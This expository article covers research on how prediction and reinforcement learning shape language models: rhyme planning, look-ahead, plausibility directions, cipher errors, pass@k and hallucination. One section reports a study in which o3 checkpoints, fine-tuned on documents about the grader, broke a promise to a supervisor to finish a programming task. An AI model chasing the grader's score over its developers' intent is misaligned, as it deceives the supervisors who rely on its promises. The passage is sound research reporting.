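Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for rhyming couplets. One began with a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of that line and then look for a word that rhymed.

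These features affected the whole line as well as its last word, and contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another poem, whose first line ended in "light", activating a feature for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the new word but no longer rhymes. The researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, they tried a similar change at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

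This is strong evidence that the model can select a word in advance and write towards it. It is unclear how regularly it does so, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning the word.

The result also does not show that next-token prediction produced the planning. Prediction could have done so through pre-caching, since choosing a rhyme at the line break helps predict the end of the line. But reinforcement learning rewards complete answers and might train planning more directly. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning did change some of this model's features, by combining several concepts from pretraining into general features for harmful requests.

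### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

The internal activity of language models often contains information about words several tokens ahead. One explanation is that the models plan. Another, known as the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. For example, a feature for recipes makes "flour" more likely both as the next word and as the fifth word from now, even if the model has not planned ahead.

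Rofin and colleagues compared these explanations in Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model with about two billion weights. They could not repeat its training to separate the parts of the gradient, as they had with Othello, so they estimated each feature's role from the finished model. They removed a feature at one position and measured how much every following prediction changed:

Q = total change in all later predictions / change in the prediction of the next token

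If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 nats and later predictions by a total of 0.05 nats, Q is 5. A high Q suggests pre-caching, and a low Q suggests that the feature mainly helps predict the next token.

They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's activity, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the map used. If look-ahead came from planning, the features with high Q should have matched best, but features with higher Q tended to match less closely at every distance. Pre-cached features therefore contributed less to look-ahead than features that served the next token.

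Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It counts against planning as a general explanation of look-ahead, but not against the rhyme result, because the map was trained on a broad sample of text, in which rhyming couplets are rare, and "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, further ahead than the map reached. The models were also trained differently. A model might use planning for only a few tasks, with most look-ahead coming from breadcrumbs.

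Pre-cached features had a recognisable use in Gemma 2. Features related to code and other formal structure were especially likely to have very high or very low values of Q. When the researchers strengthened features with high Q, the model wrote more code and punctuation. This makes sense because an opening bracket, for instance, constrains text that may come much later.

### Improbable and impossible events

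Line widths and sums have exact values, but much of what affects ordinary text, such as whether an event could happen, does not. Cooling a drink with ice is normal, cooling it with snow is unusual, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday makes no sense. Language models learn from text that includes fiction, jokes and mistakes, and next-token training does not label sentences as possible or impossible.

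A model's output probabilities are a poor guide to whether an event is impossible or just unlikely. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than to some unlikely but possible alternatives, presumably because related words like "car" and "brake" often occur together. That need not be a failure of prediction, since the objective rewards matching what people write.

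Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They used pairs of sentences that differed in category, such as one improbable and one impossible, and recorded the model's vector at the final full stop of each. The direction for a pair of categories was

direction = average of (vector for one sentence − vector for the other)

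For each new pair of sentences, the researchers compared how far each sentence's vector lay along this direction. The new sentences came from other datasets and included different kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with two wings. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the directions separated improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

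In models with at least two billion weights, the directions distinguished every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. They also worked on sentences designed to mislead, such as research "funded by the microscope", where sentence probabilities were systematically wrong. The models therefore contained information about plausibility that their output probabilities did not reliably reflect. Results for smaller models were mixed.

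Lepori and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B through training. Directions that separated nonsense from everything else appeared first, and the one that separated improbable from impossible events appeared last. The directions also appeared in this order as models got larger and from early layers to late ones.

People do not always agree about what is possible, and the directions reflected some of this disagreement. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used a sentence's position along three directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible. They left out each sentence in turn and predicted its result from the others. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

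| Someone is about to... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In Brown University's article, Lepori says that where people were evenly split, the models also assigned a probability of roughly 50%. Strictly, that probability comes from the statistical model the researchers fitted to people's answers. The language models supplied the positions along the three directions.

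It is also uncertain what the direction between improbable and impossible events represents. Positions along it were related to how likely people thought an event was, how easily they could imagine it, and whether the sentence made sense and was grammatical. Any of these could help separate the two categories even if the model does not represent possibility itself.

Evidence that the models use the directions is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activity of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. The unmodified Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". With the direction for impossible events added, its completions included "new song" and "video game". Overall, the completions became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to nonsensical. But the researchers compared them only with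 completions from the unmodified models, and adding an unrelated direction might also have made the completions more surprising.

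## Shift ciphers and the marks that prediction training leaves on behaviour

In most of the earlier cases, researchers compared a network's internals with its training objective. The objective can also be a guide to behaviour, even on tasks that do not seem to involve prediction. Some of the best evidence that it matters on such tasks comes from experiments with shift ciphers, a simple kind of code.

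### One rule, unequal results

A shift cipher encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "ecv". To decode a message, number the letters from 0 to 25 and calculate

original letter = (coded letter − shift) mod 26

For the "g" in "png", this gives (6 − 13) mod 26 = 19, which is "t". The rule is the same for every shift, so a program that applies it can decode any message.

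McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 did not behave like such a program. They gave the model the shift and an example, then asked it to decode a message. For a shift of 13, they used sentences from a news site, versions with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and versions with the words also shuffled. After both changes, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

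The size of the shift made an even larger difference. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. No other shift except 13 reached 3%. The three easy shifts are also the most common on the web. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. But GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common of the three in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

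### Reasoning from the training task to behaviour

McCoy and colleagues chose these tests by asking what problem language models were trained to solve, which they call the teleological approach. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year and find them months later. As one would expect, these birds do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried seeds.

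For a language model, the approach considers the training task, the training data and the architecture. McCoy and colleagues derived three main predictions from it:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.
- They will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is likely text, but this effect will be weaker.

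The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. A model that predicts text looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a coded word fits "owl" nine times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at that point in the sentence. The odds are then 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1, in favour of "own", the wrong word. A word's likelihood in the sentence matters here only because the model's decoding is uncertain. A perfect decoder would give "own" no chance of having produced the coded word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the network carries it out.

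GPT-4 made this mistake, changing "owl" to "own" in "a bridge of their owl". When sentences each contained one such odd word, it produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes answered with a well-known saying, and once with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Word frequency doesn't explain every error, since GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as the less common "decryption", presumably because the instructions were about ciphers.

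The same pattern appeared in GPT-4's results on other tasks:

| Task | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|
| Join letters into an acronym | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |
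| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is a shuffled sentence: 53% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is an ordinary sentence: 21% | Input is a shuffled sentence: 11% |

Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways. In another example from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

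These comparisons vary how common the task or the text is, while keeping the model and the complexity of the task fixed. They do not vary the training objective, so they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the data. A network trained to fill in blanks in the same text would also get many more examples of a shift of 13 than of a shift of 2. The preference for likely answers is more closely tied to prediction, because the objective directly rewards giving likely text a high probability. GPT-4 also received further training, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis.

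They argue that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any is impossible. Even so, they correctly predicted, without looking inside the network, which errors would be common. They could infer a good deal about GPT-4's behaviour on unusual tasks from the objective and the data together, but nothing about the mechanism that produced it.

### What shrank in reasoning models

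GPT-4 had to answer immediately in most of these tests. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), researchers prompted models to decode one letter at a time, which made them much more accurate but still left many errors. A model also generates its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, by prediction, so that text can contain the same kinds of mistake.

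In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study, this time with o1. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a long chain of thought, probably after much next-word prediction. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time.

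The gap returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same.

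On the cipher task, the probability of the answer affected accuracy no less for o1 than for GPT-4. o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 was still more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds of message.

Later tests produced similar results, although none repeats the whole study. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded 36% of natural text and 20% of random text with a shift of 12, using the best of three prompts. *CipherBank* (2025), which presents a collection of decoding problems, reports errors in which a fluent but unrelated sentence replaces the message. For example, "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" became "Welcome, once more, securely within".

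*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of writing better instructions for models, including some trained to reason. The method raised accuracy more on rare shifts than on common ones, perhaps because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. If so, models struggle with rare shifts partly because they don't find the right procedure, rather than because they can't carry it out.

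*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on short computer programs instead of ciphers, written both in a standard form and in one that went against normal expectations. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unfamiliar form but was still less accurate, and a larger token allowance did not solve the problem. Familiarity therefore still affected how difficult the task was for a leading model of 2025, but this does not set a limit on what later models can do.

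*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers give small models random strings of letters and ask which shift produced them. A random string is equally compatible with every shift, so any consistent bias in the answers must come from the model.

### How reinforcement learning depends on prediction

The results for o1 raise the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities or makes better use of those that prediction training already produced. Much of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

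In one common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the update for each attempt depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and the others' is about −0.38, so training reinforces the success. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 7.7% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time, but 0.008% for a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a starting model that occasionally solves some problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result for many settings.

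Prediction training may leave a lot for reinforcement learning to improve. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) identify mechanisms by which reinforcement learning improves on next-token prediction in a simplified setting where the training data come from a mixture of distributions.

### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

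To compare models before and after reinforcement learning, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

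A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training makes it solve one problem on 90% of attempts and never solve the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

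| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Longer training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the same pretrained model solved 23 at least once. A version from a different run of reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In one group of programming problems, however, the trained version solved one that the original had not, though it missed four that the original had solved.

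A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, especially over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest solvable problems. Guessing is also less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where each answer has to pass several tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of solutions the original model could already produce.

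They got a different result with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model did better than the model it started from at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation usually trains a model to predict the tokens of those solutions, so the prediction objective can extend the range of problems a model can solve when the data contain better reasoning.

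### Replies from work on combined skills

Reinforcement learning seems to add more under some conditions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to each is needed for the next. Models trained on pairs of problems did better on chains of three than models that received ordinary reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts per problem, so they do not show whether the original models could have solved the same chains in hundreds of attempts.

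*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Its experiments first taught small models individual skills, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. These models learned to combine the skills in new ways, but in models without the earlier teaching, reinforcement learning only amplified existing abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues by arguing that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its initial abilities.

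Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. If one success in 256 attempts counts, many of the gains from reinforcement learning are not new capabilities. But someone who cannot check the answers cannot pick out the one success, so for them an increase from 10% to 28% on new problems is a real gain. Yue and colleagues also studied open models of modest size. They did not settle whether much longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment could produce skills that the original model lacked altogether.

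### What the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can leave its own marks on behaviour. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers want, and another tries to get a high score from the grader, the program that scores its answers. When the answers the developers want are also the ones that score highly, both models get the same reward, so the objective does not distinguish between them. They will behave differently when other answers score higher.

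In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this with saved versions of o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. They then gave the models a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

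An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Later versions also followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly, on average, when choosing a programming style, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was weaker or uncertain in some tests. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results.

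### Does prediction make models guess?

Language models often give a confident wrong answer when they should say that they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Prediction training can encourage a network to guess when it lacks the relevant information. Suppose texts about little-known people always state a birthday, and the network has no information about one person's birthday. The word "unknown" never appears at that point in the text, so giving it any probability would raise the expected loss. The best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. A date drawn from this distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365.

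Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for facts that follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If N is a billion, 20% of the examples are facts that occur once, and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 19%. Facts that occur once matter because they indicate how many others are missing. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample, many more probably don't appear in it at all.

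The term δ measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability and how often such answers occur in the training data. If the two differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss, so prediction training tends to make δ small. A model can avoid wrong answers by always answering "I don't know", but then its answers no longer match the training data and δ is large.

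The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. This supports the view that the training objective contributes to guessing. But Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only their initial training. Later training can move a model away from the distribution of text. For instance, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

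An earlier version of the theory also defined truth very narrowly, counting a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai and colleagues blame the survival of guessing mainly on how people grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

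p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.9, so guessing no longer pays below the threshold.

### Guessing in the models of 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scores factual knowledge in a similar way. Its AA-Omniscience test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

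In one set of results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next two lowest rates were 12% and 13%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that hallucination rates were generally high when the test was new.

Language models usually begin with prediction training, so differences like these suggest that this stage alone does not determine how often a finished model guesses. This is compatible with the proof by Kalai and colleagues, which applies to models before later training. Different rewards for declining to answer could explain the range, but so could differences in the models' size, data and design.

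The result for such a small model suggests that a low rate does not require much knowledge. The most accurate model in the same results, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly but was not among the three with the lowest rates. A model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.
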